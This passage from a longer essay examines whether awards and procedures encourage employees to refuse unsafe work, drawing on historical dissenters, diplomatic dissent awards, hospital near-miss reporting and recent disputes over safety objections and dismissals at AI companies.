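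Unlike everyone else described here, she was employed to look for reasons to refuse. The company could not legally market the drug while her objections stood. Her superiors at the FDA supported her, and she had no stock that would gain from the drug's sale. The company's pressure was unpleasant, but she risked much less than an AI engineer who defies their own employer. She stayed at the FDA until 2005.

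Kelsey was also the only one of these people honoured by her own employer, if the president counts as head of the government she worked for. In 2010 the FDA also named an annual staff award after her. Other reviewers can see from such an honour that their leaders want them to be careful, much as loan officers at the Ugandan bank saw from the certificates that their leaders valued help. But Kelsey refused before any such award existed, so her case is better evidence for giving safety staff the authority to stop a release than for giving them medals afterwards.

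### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an expert on the rubber seals between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets, which his employer, Morton Thiokol, made for NASA. He had no authority to stop a launch. In July 1985 he warned his managers in a memo that a failure of the seals could kill the crew.

On 27 January 1986, the night before the shuttle Challenger was due to launch, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at Thiokol feared the cold would stiffen the seals. In a conference call with NASA, they advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete. The worst leak had followed the coldest launch, but the seals had also leaked on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk in private. One of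 them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly gave evidence and documents to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. Managers then excluded him from the redesign of the seals, and some colleagues and neighbours shunned him. He suffered severe stress, left the company and became a lecturer on engineering ethics. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility for repeatedly trying to warn of the danger.

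Another Thiokol employee, Allan McDonald, was in a position even closer to the AI engineer's. He was the company's senior representative at the launch site and refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a superior in Utah signed it instead. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified, but reversed the decision when members of Congress threatened its government contracts. He then led the redesign of the seals. Political pressure restored his authority within months, which Boisjoly's award could not have done.

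Refusing to sign did not stop the Challenger launch because Thiokol needed only one manager who was willing to sign. If an AI company can likewise ask someone else to sign, an award that persuades one more engineer to refuse may achieve little unless it also makes her colleagues less willing to sign in her place.

### The BART engineers

In the early 1970s, three engineers working on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway for the San Francisco area, worried that its automatic train control system had not been tested enough. Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee told their managers, who took little notice. In late 1971 the engineers secretly approached members of BART's board, one of whom took up their cause and gave information to the press. The board sided with the managers, who dismissed all three in March 1972.

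BART opened that September. Three weeks later, a faulty electronic component caused a train to speed up when it should have slowed down at Fremont station. The train ran off the end of the track, injuring several people. The engineers had warned about poor testing in general but not about that component, so the crash supported their concern without proving all of it.

The engineers struggled for months to find comparable work. They sued BART for $875,000 and settled for $75,000, of which their lawyers took 40%, leaving each man about $15,000. When managers first asked who had gone to the board, the engineers denied that it was them, which weakened their case and is something an award jury would also have to consider. The lie is understandable given their fear of dismissal, and it does not make their technical warning less sound, but a jury that demanded spotless conduct might have rejected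 them.

In 1975 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), their profession's main association, supported them by submitting a brief to the court arguing that engineers have a duty to protect the public. In 1978 the IEEE group that later became its Society on Social Implications of Technology gave the three men its first award for outstanding service in the public interest, now named after the engineer Carl Barus. The next winner, in 1979, was Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job with New York City after warning that a new computer system could slow down police dispatching.

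The Barus award is the closest precedent for an honour for AI staff, because engineers give it to people whose careers suffered because they protected the public. Unlike the Future of Life Award, it does not require winners to have saved millions of people. But its first winners had already lost their jobs, and the court brief probably gave them more practical help than the honour did.

### Why some honours took decades

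The delays varied from two years to 55, and much of the difference came from secrecy.

| Person | Act | Story public | Honour | Years after act | Years after story became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov | 1962 | 1995 | Future of Life Award, 2017 (after his death) | 55 | 22 |
| Petrov | 1983 | 1998 | World Citizen Award, 2004 | 21 | 6 |
| Petrov | 1983 | 1998 | Dresden Prize, 2013 | 30 | 15 |
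| Petrov | 1983 | 1998 | Future of Life Award, 2018 (after his death) | 35 | 20 |
| Kelsey | 1960 | 1962 | President's medal, 1962 | 2 | Less than 1 |
| Boisjoly | 1986 | 1986 | American Association for the Advancement of Science, 1988 | 2 | 2 |
| BART engineers | 1971 | 1972 | IEEE award, 1978 | 7 | 6 |

Soviet secrecy accounts for 33 of the 55 years before Arkhipov's award and 15 of the 21 years before Petrov's first. Once the public knew what they had done, everyone except Arkhipov received some honour within about six years. AI companies are less secretive than the Soviet military, but an engineer who has promised to keep test results confidential may also wait a long time before a prize jury can learn what she did.

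Even the shorter delays were too long for the honours to help with immediate costs. The BART engineers needed work in 1972, and their certificate came six years later. A prize awarded two years after a dismissal may restore someone's reputation, but it cannot help them pay rent during those two years.

The Americans' stories became public quickly because something had gone visibly wrong, though in Kelsey's case mostly abroad. Boisjoly failed to stop the launch, the BART engineers failed to stop the railway from opening, and the accidents that followed helped make people take their warnings seriously. If Thiokol had listened to Boisjoly, NASA would have launched on a warmer day and few people outside the industry would know his name.

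### What the cases leave open

None of these people could have acted for the honour they received, because the Future of Life Award did not exist until 2017 and the BART engineers were the first winners of the IEEE's award. Petrov said repeatedly that he had only been doing his job. Their cases, like those Beri and Baker collected, can't show whether a prize would sway someone more hesitant.

Records of honours also omit people whose objections proved unnecessary or harmful. Someone may have objected to a launch, lost the argument and watched the rocket fly safely. Because of outcome bias, nobody honours that person, even if the objection was reasonable. A drug reviewer may have delayed a useful medicine for two years on equally thin evidence, and patients may have died without it, but their families would probably never know the reviewer's name. Without such cases, it is impossible to say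 how often refusals like Kelsey's do good.

Successful refusals can also remain unknown to the public. The world learned about B-59 because Orlov talked to a journalist, and about Petrov because a retired commander wrote a memoir. If Orlov and the commander had kept quiet, the two most famous examples of people averting nuclear war might still be unknown. Military and company archives could contain many similar cases, or hardly any.

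No study has measured whether any of these honours changed what other people did. Measuring this would be difficult because a disaster that leads to an honour often also leads to new rules. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers two months after Kelsey received her medal. If other reviewers became more willing to refuse a drug after that, they may have been following her example, using their new powers, or thinking of the children whom thalidomide had harmed.

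## Institutions that reward dissent and the reporting of errors

An honour given once to a famous person provides little evidence of whether anyone followed their example. Some institutions reward dissent every year or thank staff for thousands of small reports. Their records are better evidence of what employees will do for a modest reward and whether employers still punish them for speaking up.

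### An award for diplomats who disagree

In 1967 political officers at the US embassy in Saigon saw their reports on the Vietnam War edited to remove bad news. That December, as The Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Courageous Colleagues* (2024) recounts, the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the union and professional association of American diplomats, announced two awards for intellectual courage, which it first gave in 1968. In 1971 the State Department created its Dissent Channel, a confidential route for sending objections to senior officials, who must reply.

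There are now four awards: the Harriman for entry-level officers, the Rivkin for mid-level officers, the Herter for senior officers, and the Harris for specialists, such as security engineers. Winners receive a trophy and $4,000. AFSA's current rules allow nominations of up to 700 words from colleagues or anyone else who knows what the person did, except spouses and the dissenters themselves. The dissent must have taken place within the past four years. Political appointees are ineligible because the awards are meant to encourage career staff to speak frankly.

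AFSA's *Awards and Honors* also requires that the dissent be non-public, though it accepts any such channel, including meetings, emails to superiors and the Dissent Channel. An earlier version of the rules, AFSA's *Dissent Awards*, explicitly excluded objections aired in the media or on blogs. A prize with similar rules could honour the engineer who found the missing test for telling an executive about it, but not for telling a journalist.

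The rule makes it easier for the employer to take part, since few officials would applaud an employee who had just embarrassed them in the newspapers. For decades, AFSA held the ceremony at the State Department. The head of the diplomatic service co-sponsored it, and the Secretary of State or a deputy often attended. But the award offers nothing to people whom the internal channels have failed.

AFSA also seldom honours outright disobedience, and the clearest exceptions came decades late. Hiram Bingham defied orders in Marseille in 1940 and 1941 by issuing visas to more than 2,000 Jews and anti-Nazi refugees, and was eventually forced out of the service. AFSA honoured him in 2002, after his death. In 2025 it gave posthumous awards to diplomats who had saved people during the Holocaust, 12 of them according to a letter in The Foreign Service Journal's *Resisting Injustice* (2026).

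### What happened to the winners

AFSA says dissent will "absolutely not" hurt a diplomat's career and that it would be "hard pressed" to find a winner whose career suffered. It lists winners who became ambassadors and assistant secretaries. The Foreign Service Journal (2013) reports that most winners of the two awards for less senior officers later joined the senior ranks, and that they became ambassadors more often than other diplomats.

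That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of dissent. Colleagues probably nominate people they already admire, and someone who can write a persuasive objection is likely to be good at other parts of the job. It would be fairer to compare the winners with equally able officers who kept quiet, or with those who dissented and won nothing.

Kopp's *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* describes how Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dacca, endorsed his staff's protest in 1971 at American silence over mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. The US government recalled him and his career stalled. The American Foreign Service Association gave him the Herter Award the same year, and the Secretary of State, who had reportedly called the protest "outrageous", presided at the ceremony.

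"Tex" Harris reported on human rights abuses in Argentina in 1977 and received very poor performance ratings. According to *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984), he was not promoted between then and 1984, when he won the Rivkin Award. AFSA later named the specialists' award after him. Thomas Boyatt lost his post as director of Cypriot affairs within days of sending a dissent cable in 1974, but later became an ambassador.

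In *AFSA Constructive Dissent Award Winners*, Dorman (2013) contacted people who had won a dissent award between 1990 and 2012, and eight took part.

| Winner | Dissent | Effect on career, in the winner's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Rubin | Urged intervention in Bosnia, with 12 colleagues | The dissent helped, but the award probably cost him one posting |
| Michael Guest | Objected to unequal treatment of diplomats' same-sex partners | Resigned in 2007 after nothing changed |
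| Dennis Jett | Opposed giving aid to Mozambique's government while it stalled on a peace deal | No harm that he could see; the award probably helped |
| Keith Mines | Proposed that the UN manage Iraq's political transition | No harm; may have gained him a job |
| Diana Putman | Opposed a military plan for treating rape survivors in Congo | Promoted, though generals criticised her for the rest of her posting |
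| Dean Kaplan | Questioned bypassing Nigeria's courts to extradite suspects | No harm |
| Edmund McWilliams | Criticised American ties with Indonesia's military | Critical evaluations ended his career |
| André de Nesnera | Let Voice of America broadcast parts of an interview with the Taliban's leader | Did not comment |

None of the eight regretted dissenting. Dorman concludes that dissent and recognition do not usually harm a career. That is a reasonable reading of the replies, though the group was small and its members chose to reply. Two of the seven who discussed their careers left the service for reasons connected with their dissent, including Michael Guest, who is on AFSA's list of success stories.

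The interviews suggest that one powerful ally can do more for a dissenter than an award. After Rubin's group letter leaked to the *New York Times*, Secretary of State Warren Christopher invited the signatories to his office and took steps to prevent retaliation. Jett got his way on Mozambique by phoning Susan Rice at the White House after the State Department told him to sign the agreement. He thinks being proved right matters most, which is outcome bias again, but he believes that opposing the invasion of Iraq would have ended a career even if the dissenter was later proved right.

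Arthur Purcell was a labour specialist in Australia. When his ambassador refused to forward his reports in 1977, he sent as many as a dozen through the Dissent Channel. He received the lowest rating of his career and took early retirement. A grievance board later found that he had been penalised for using the channel and ordered the bad ratings removed from his file. It declined to reprimand the two ambassadors, saying they were political appointees and had no personnel files to put a letter in.

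### Did the awards produce more dissent?

From 1968 to 2011, AFSA gave its dissent awards to 127 individual diplomats, to Rubin's group of 13, and to the hostages held in Tehran. That is about three dissenters a year. No one has compared the diplomatic service with a similar one that had no award, but the number of dissent cables roughly indicates whether the awards made much difference.

Diplomats sent 123 cables between 1971 and late 1984, according to Bird. The annual number peaked at 28 in 1977, when the Carter administration encouraged the practice. It fell to five in 1983 and three in most of 1984, when many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. Purcell may have sent 12 of the 28, but without those the 1977 figure would still be three times that of 1983. The awards existed throughout, so they cannot explain the change. The attitude of the people in charge is a more likely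 cause, though the head of the diplomatic service argued at the time that fewer cables might mean officers were being heard in other ways.

In 2013 AFSA found nobody worthy of the Herter Award, for the fifth time in seven years, and gave no Harris Award either. Yet diplomats had sent 42 dissent cables since 2007, compared with 38 in the seven years before (The Washington Times, 2013). AFSA's president, Susan Johnson, suspected that colleagues were increasingly nominating people for what would once have counted as ordinary professional behaviour. She also thought that senior posts had become more political. An anonymous official complained that many recent cables attacked a policy without proposing an alternative.

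If Johnson was right about the nominations, diplomats had come to see ordinary professionalism as brave. An award for courage might encourage that view.

The kind of dissent that wins awards has also changed. Early winners mostly challenged foreign policy, while recent ones have mostly challenged administrative procedures, probably because those challenges succeed more often. James Rider, who won the Harriman Award in 2013, spent two years with a colleague emailing the State Department about a loophole in its citizenship rules before it issued a clarification. An AI company might similarly give awards for better test paperwork but none for questioning a launch. Those awards would still be useful, since the engineer's case began with paperwork.

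A few signs suggest that the awards influence people who never win. Mines says the *Washington Post*'s coverage of his award ceremony drew far more attention to his argument than his cable had. Rubin and a fellow signatory regularly spoke about dissent to new recruits. Recruits who meet a dissenter with a good career see that dissent need not ruin one, which they would not learn from a notice about the Dissent Channel, but nobody has measured whether they dissent more often afterwards.

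### The awards without the employer

In March 2025 ten diplomats sent a cable opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), where most of them worked, and they won that year's Rivkin Award. AFSA's *2025 Awards for Constructive Dissent* credits the cable with prompting questions from Congress, but the government still closed the agency. One signatory, Andrea Capellán, said the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the cable existed. Another, Eric Burkett, was proud to have signed "no matter how fruitless it appears to have been".

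The government laid off some of the ten, but this does not seem to have been punishment for the cable, since it laid off their colleagues as well. Sam Kraegel, one of those laid off, called the award "the honor of a lifetime" (Murphy, 2025, *AFSA Honors RIFed AID Staff for Constructive Dissent*). That year's Herter Award went to Carrie Muntean, who had circulated a 20-page paper on the State Department's leadership shortly before she retired. She took the honour as proof that her work had value "even if the powers that be did not see it".

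AFSA held its 2024 ceremony at the State Department. It held the 2025 ceremony at Georgetown University, where AFSA's president criticised "the heavy hand of politicization", as The Foreign Service Journal's *2025 AFSA Awards Celebrate Diplomatic Excellence* (2026) reports. The awards clearly still meant a great deal to the winners. But certificates at the Ugandan bank described earlier worked partly because they came from the chief executive. Junior diplomats cannot infer from a ceremony held outside the State Department that the Secretary of State welcomes objections.

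In late summer 2026 AFSA surveyed its members again and received 1,061 responses. According to AFSA's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some said that reports from abroad now had to match Washington's political views, and that unwelcome news went unreported. The survey may exaggerate how common this is, because respondents chose whether to answer and AFSA is a union in open conflict with the administration. Still, officers in Saigon were making the same complaint in 1967, and almost six decades of awards for people who resisted that pressure have not removed it.

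### Good catches in hospitals

Many hospitals now reward a much smaller act, reporting a near miss. Suppose a nurse notices that a syringe contains ten times the prescribed dose and sets it aside. The patient is unharmed, so she could easily say nothing. If she reports it, these hospitals call it a "good catch" and thank her with a certificate, a mention at a meeting or a small prize.

*The Good Catch Pilot Program* (Mick, Wood and Massey, 2007) describes an early scheme at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. The hospital adopted the friendlier name "good catch", asked nurses for a safety report at the end of each shift, and had senior executives sponsor rewards. Reports of potential errors rose from 175 to 2,744. The hospital made all three changes together, so the rewards may explain only part of the increase. Asking nurses for the reports would probably have raised the number a good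 deal by itself, as a plain instruction did in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment.

More reports do not always mean less harm. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 near misses a month and staff report 50 of them. If a new scheme raises that to 500 but nobody repairs the causes, patients are no safer than before. If the hospital then repairs some causes and near misses fall to 600, staff who still report half of them will file 300. The hospital is now safer, but a manager who judged the scheme by the number of reports would think it was failing, because reports fell by 200. The manager needs a measure that does not depend on staff reports, such as having outsiders check a random sample of patients' records.

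One remedy is to recognise people for reports that lead to fixes. *Patient Safety Reporting Systems* (Herzer and colleagues, 2012) describes a scheme at Johns Hopkins in which a team investigated reported hazards and good catch awards went to people whose reports had led to improvements. Colleagues then heard who had reported the hazard and how it was fixed. This could discourage reports of problems that are hard to solve, but it gives staff a reason to believe that reporting works.

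An AI company could easily copy this. Its testers probably come across many small faults, such as an evaluation run on the wrong version or a safety filter switched off during a test. The company could thank them for reporting these faults, and they would not have to risk their careers to earn that recognition.

### Scientists who retract their own work

The colleague who listed an old test as a pass might discover the mistake himself. The Ctrl-Z Award, named after the keyboard shortcut for "undo", rewards scientists who find substantial errors in their own published work and correct them. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), the parent organisation of the website Retraction Watch, launched the award in spring 2026, and winners receive $2,500.

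Alyssa Smith, the first junior winner, was a doctoral student looking for a job when she found a small mathematical mistake in a paper she had published six months earlier. While correcting it, she discovered a fatal error in the code that had collected the data. Her new analysis supported the original findings, but so much had changed that the paper had to be retracted. The senior winner, Kate Laskowski, learned in 2019 of suspicious duplicate values in data from a collaborator. Her investigation led to the retraction of three of her own papers and to scrutiny that brought the collaborator's total retractions to 19. The judges, Dorothy Bishop and Jennifer Byrne, both study research integrity. They also commended Pamela Ronald, who had retracted two influential papers after finding that bacterial strains had been mislabelled.

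Laskowski thought the retractions might end her career, but colleagues supported her. The Center notes that researchers who correct their own work rarely damage their reputations. If so, the fear the award addresses is mostly mistaken, and publicising a few researchers who corrected their work without harm could be enough to reduce it. Smith said she had wished she could talk to someone who had been through the same thing, and hoped to be that person for others. The award is too new to have shown any effect.

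AI staff have better grounds for fear, so publicity alone would reassure them less. But a prize for refusal could borrow one feature of the Ctrl-Z Award, which honours the person who made the mistake. That would give the colleague with the old test a way to correct it without being cast as the wrongdoer when someone else wins an award.

### A right to an answer, and a bonus for stopping

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of nuclear power plants, relies more on procedure than on recognition. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". The opinion goes to a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. Managers can also give awards to employees whose opinions improve the agency's work.

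In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The agency disagreed and the plant kept running, but Peck got a reasoned reply from people who had studied the question. Such a procedure may be more useful than a medal to the engineer who thinks a test is too weak, because it offers a way to settle before the launch whether she is right. It would need to be much faster than a nuclear regulator's review, which can take months.

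X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, rewards teams that end their own projects. In a 2016 TED talk, *The unexpected benefit of celebrating failure*, its head, Astro Teller, said that X had given a bonus to every member of these teams, which ranged from two people to more than 30. Colleagues also applauded them, and some were promoted. Without such rewards, a team that found a fatal flaw in its project would have a strong reason to hide it, because its members would lose their work and standing by admitting it.

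This is the closest of these schemes to paying for a refusal. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, it could work because the bonus offsets part of what the team would gain by carrying on. However, X saves money when it abandons a hopeless project early, whereas an AI company that withdraws a finished model gives up revenue and may fall behind its rivals. X also does not have to decide who was right, because the whole team agrees to stop. The account comes from the head of the laboratory and includes no comparison to show how many projects would have ended without the bonus.

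### Paying for silence by accident

Many employers reward workers when no problems are reported. A factory might give each member of a 20-person crew $200 after three months without a recorded injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist during that time costs the crew $4,000, and everyone will know who reported it. The bonus is meant to make people careful, but the crew also gets it if injured workers hide their injuries.

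*Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (Pransky, Snyder and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of 98 industrial workers. More than 85% had work-related symptoms and 30% had lost work time or needed lighter duties, yet fewer than 5% had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year. Workers mentioned fear of reprisal and managers who had ignored earlier reports. Managers wanted to reach a target of no reported injuries, and the researchers thought that safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting.

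The study was small and could not separate the effect of the incentives from other factors. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the research in 2012 and found only two studies of whether incentive schemes affected injury reporting. Neither found a link, although experts told the office that bonuses based on injury rates could discourage reporting. The danger is plausible, but its size is unknown. An AI company can avoid it at no cost by never tying a team's bonus to having a quarter without safety incidents.

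### What the lasting schemes have in common

The schemes that receive thousands of reports require very little from the person making each one. A nurse who sets aside a syringe loses a minute, and no single report decides anything important. Dissent cables require far more from the people who send them, and about ten arrive each year, according to Kopp. An AI company should therefore expect many reports of small faults and very few refusals, even if it rewards both.

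Protection from blame comes next, and it has to cover both the person who made the error and the person who noticed it. Hospitals and the Ctrl-Z Award try to provide this. The State Department promised it to Purcell but broke the promise, and other officers would have learned from that faster than from any award ceremony.

People also need to see that their dissent and error reports lead to action. Johns Hopkins publicised repairs, the nuclear regulator must answer each objector, and X ends the project. Only a handful of dissent cables have affected policy, and diplomats appear to have responded by dissenting about procedures they could change.

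AFSA's awards have lasted since 1968 despite high stakes, patchy protection and few visible results. They probably survive because they cost little and a union runs them, so no Secretary of State can cancel them. That independence kept the awards going in 2025, when the employer was hostile. But dissent cables were most common when the administration wanted them, and Rubin's group was safest when the Secretary of State invited its members in. An outside body can keep honouring dissenters under any leadership, but dissenters depend on the leadership for their safety.

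## What has happened to people who objected inside AI companies

AI companies do not generally publish how often employees object to a release or how often managers change course as a result, whereas the State Department's dissent cables left a record that could be counted. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who resigned, lost their jobs or talked to journalists, and companies dispute several of their accounts.

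### Resigning and keeping the right to speak

In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left the company. He had spent two years on its governance and safety teams, and left because he no longer trusted it to develop advanced AI responsibly. The agreement would also have barred him from revealing that it existed. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes his case.

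On 11 May Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that the stock he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. The news site Vox published an investigation on 17 May, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. OpenAI told former staff that it had never done so, which suggests that Kokotajlo kept his. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to people's stock, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it.

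More than 500 people may have signed such agreements before Kokotajlo refused. He was not seeking an award, and wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention". Within two weeks, a forum user was calling him "a bit of a heroic figure on Twitter". He gained public esteem without being chosen by a prize jury, and the publicity probably helped his finances more than a $100,000 prize could have.

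Kokotajlo could describe OpenAI's exit agreement because he had not signed it, but he was still bound to keep the company's technical secrets. An engineer who reported a missing test would find it harder to get help, because her evidence would be in company logs that she had promised not to disclose.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Of the five who still worked at the companies, only Neel Nanda gave his name, and he still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and two other former OpenAI employees who signed now work at Anthropic.

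These careers are somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears speaking up will make them unemployable. They fit De Mot and Mungan's model, in which employers with little to hide are still willing to hire a whistleblower. But the signatories were sought-after researchers, most had already left the company they criticised, and AIWI can trace only those who gave their names.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, objected to one of Google's customers rather than to a fault in a model. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and urged colleagues to oppose Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. She believed the contract made Google complicit in genocide in Gaza. Google has said the work is not aimed at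 highly sensitive or classified military uses.

Liguori says a senior manager refused to let her team discuss the contract at a meeting. In April 2026 she joined more than 600 colleagues in a petition against a separate deal with the Pentagon, but Google signed the deal. She stopped working, used up her sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on 20 October. She then criticised Google in public despite a lifelong confidentiality agreement. In early November an executive told British staff that Google would not enforce the agreement against former employees who criticised the company.

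Both Kokotajlo and Liguori got a company to change its rules on what former staff may say, but the work they objected to continued. A company loses little by dropping a gagging clause once the press has noticed it, whereas cancelling a contract or a launch costs money and may help a competitor.

Other people have resigned over broader concerns. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI dangers, left in May 2024 and said the company was devoting too little to safety. OpenAI replied that it was "ok" if meeting its safety bar delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). It had disbanded Leike's team, though it said others would continue the work. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. One was Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's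 head of safeguards research, who warned in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril". Sharma also wrote that it was hard to ensure an organisation's principles really guided its actions, according to ABC15, an Arizona television station.

Such resignations may have taken courage, but a prize jury would have trouble judging them. None of these accounts identifies a particular release that the person refused to support, so the jury could not check whether an objection was well founded.

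### Dismissals with disputed reasons

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The feature was still due for release when KFGO, an American radio station, relayed the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of her dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety, and that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objections. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague and said her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the accusation of discrimination "absolutely false".

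The timing is suspicious but does not prove retaliation. Companies do sometimes dismiss someone for misconduct soon after that person has complained about something else. To judge, outsiders would need to see the evidence of discrimination and know how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against staff who had not opposed a launch.

Devin Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and soon became one of its leaders. Kim sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal. Kim alleges that a co-founder, Jimmy Ba, rejected Kim's proposed safeguards for the chatbot Grok even though Musk expected proper safety testing, and that Ba fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on safety.

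These are allegations, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters, whose report gives only one side. Days before the lawsuit, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named Kim as its president. Like the open letter's signatories, Kim found a prominent job, but it came about nine months later and was at a safety organisation.

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The dispute is over what they shared and with whom. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) notes that all three had been posting regularly about AI safety. Eight days after the announcement, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety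 researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

| Researcher | The researcher's account |
|---|---|
| Korbak | Managers objected to the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach; talking to METR was part of his job |
| Wang | She accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes |
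| Balesni | The company said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups; he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Some of these details come from Koch's (2026) commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch founded AIWI and writes as an advocate for the three. Koch notes that OpenAI signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals, promising among other things to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

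OpenAI has not published evidence for its version. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. What the researchers' jobs allowed them to share probably matters most. Dismissing Korbak for answering METR's questions would look like retaliation if his managers had told him to answer freely, but OpenAI would have a better case if they had told him to clear each document first and he had not. The company has the records that could settle this, and the researchers may have some too.

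The three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, saying that the dismissals and the company's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is true. Colleagues who cannot see the evidence know only that three outspoken safety researchers lost their jobs, so their safest response is to say less.

OpenAI gave a similar reason earlier, in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. The Information could not establish what they had leaked, but reported that both had worked on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* quotes Aschenbrenner as saying that the discussions in question were normal at the company. Five dismissals are too few to show whether OpenAI used its confidentiality rules to remove critics or whether safety researchers get into trouble more often because their work involves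 exchanging information with people at other organisations.

An award jury could avoid part of this problem, because it could honour someone for a well-founded objection without deciding why the company later dismissed them. But the jury would still look foolish if a court then found that the winner had leaked secrets for other reasons.

### Six named cases and sixteen anonymous ones

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases for *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* and published 22. The six named cases are Kokotajlo's, which AIWI groups with the other signatories of the open letter, and five from larger technology companies.

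| Person | Concern | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company knew that its products caused harm and hid it | Testimony that shaped online safety laws in the EU and Britain |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | Resigned after a month of asking questions internally; Google ended the project |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked research on the risks of AI | Lost her job; Google set up a responsible AI unit |
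| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator produced violent and sexual pictures | Microsoft updated some safeguards but kept the product on sale |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle safety | Won two legal cases and about £10,000, but is still unemployed; his reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |

AIWI reports some change at the company in all six cases. But people become well known partly because something changed, so the file would tend to leave out those who objected in public and achieved nothing. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm its accounts. It often says that a person "contributed" to a change, which is fair but does not establish what would have happened without them.

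Poulson's is the only one of the six cases in which the company abandoned the project. The project was still secret and had no customers, which must have made it easier to drop than a model about to be released.

The 16 anonymous cases reached journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. In one OpenAI case from April 2025, insiders said the company had cut the time for safety tests on its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions instead of the ones it released. The engineer found something very similar in the logs. If the insiders were right, some OpenAI staff have already faced a decision like hers, but AIWI's account gives no sign that anyone held up a release.

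Anonymous staff now seem to account for most disclosures about AI companies. An award that required a public winner would exclude them, and some would not want even a jury to know who they were. AIWI lists a report that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails and Slack messages. The team reportedly compared news stories based on leaks with those messages to find out which employees had seen the information. Staff who believe such a tool exists may hesitate to contact a jury even in confidence.

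Surveys could reach the people who say nothing. AIWI's *Publications* reports that none of the staff AIWI surveyed at leading AI companies were confident that the government would understand their concerns or act on them. The summary doesn't say how many people responded or how AIWI found them, so the result is hard to interpret. If 80% of all staff lacked confidence, a random sample of ten would be unanimous about one time in nine, but a sample of 100 almost never would be. People who are already worried may also be more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's survey.

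The result is still plausible, and it would matter if it were typical. People seem more willing to report when they expect someone to act, as in Fiorin's study. A prize would do little to convince an engineer that a regulator will understand her evidence.

Worry about unsafe models appears to be fairly common. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought AI was gaining power faster than people were learning to control it. Two dozen is a small fraction of the thousands who work at these companies, and reporters look for worried people, but it is many more than the number known to have refused to work on a release. Some of those who worried but did not refuse may have been satisfied by an internal answer, or have judged that they could do more good by staying.

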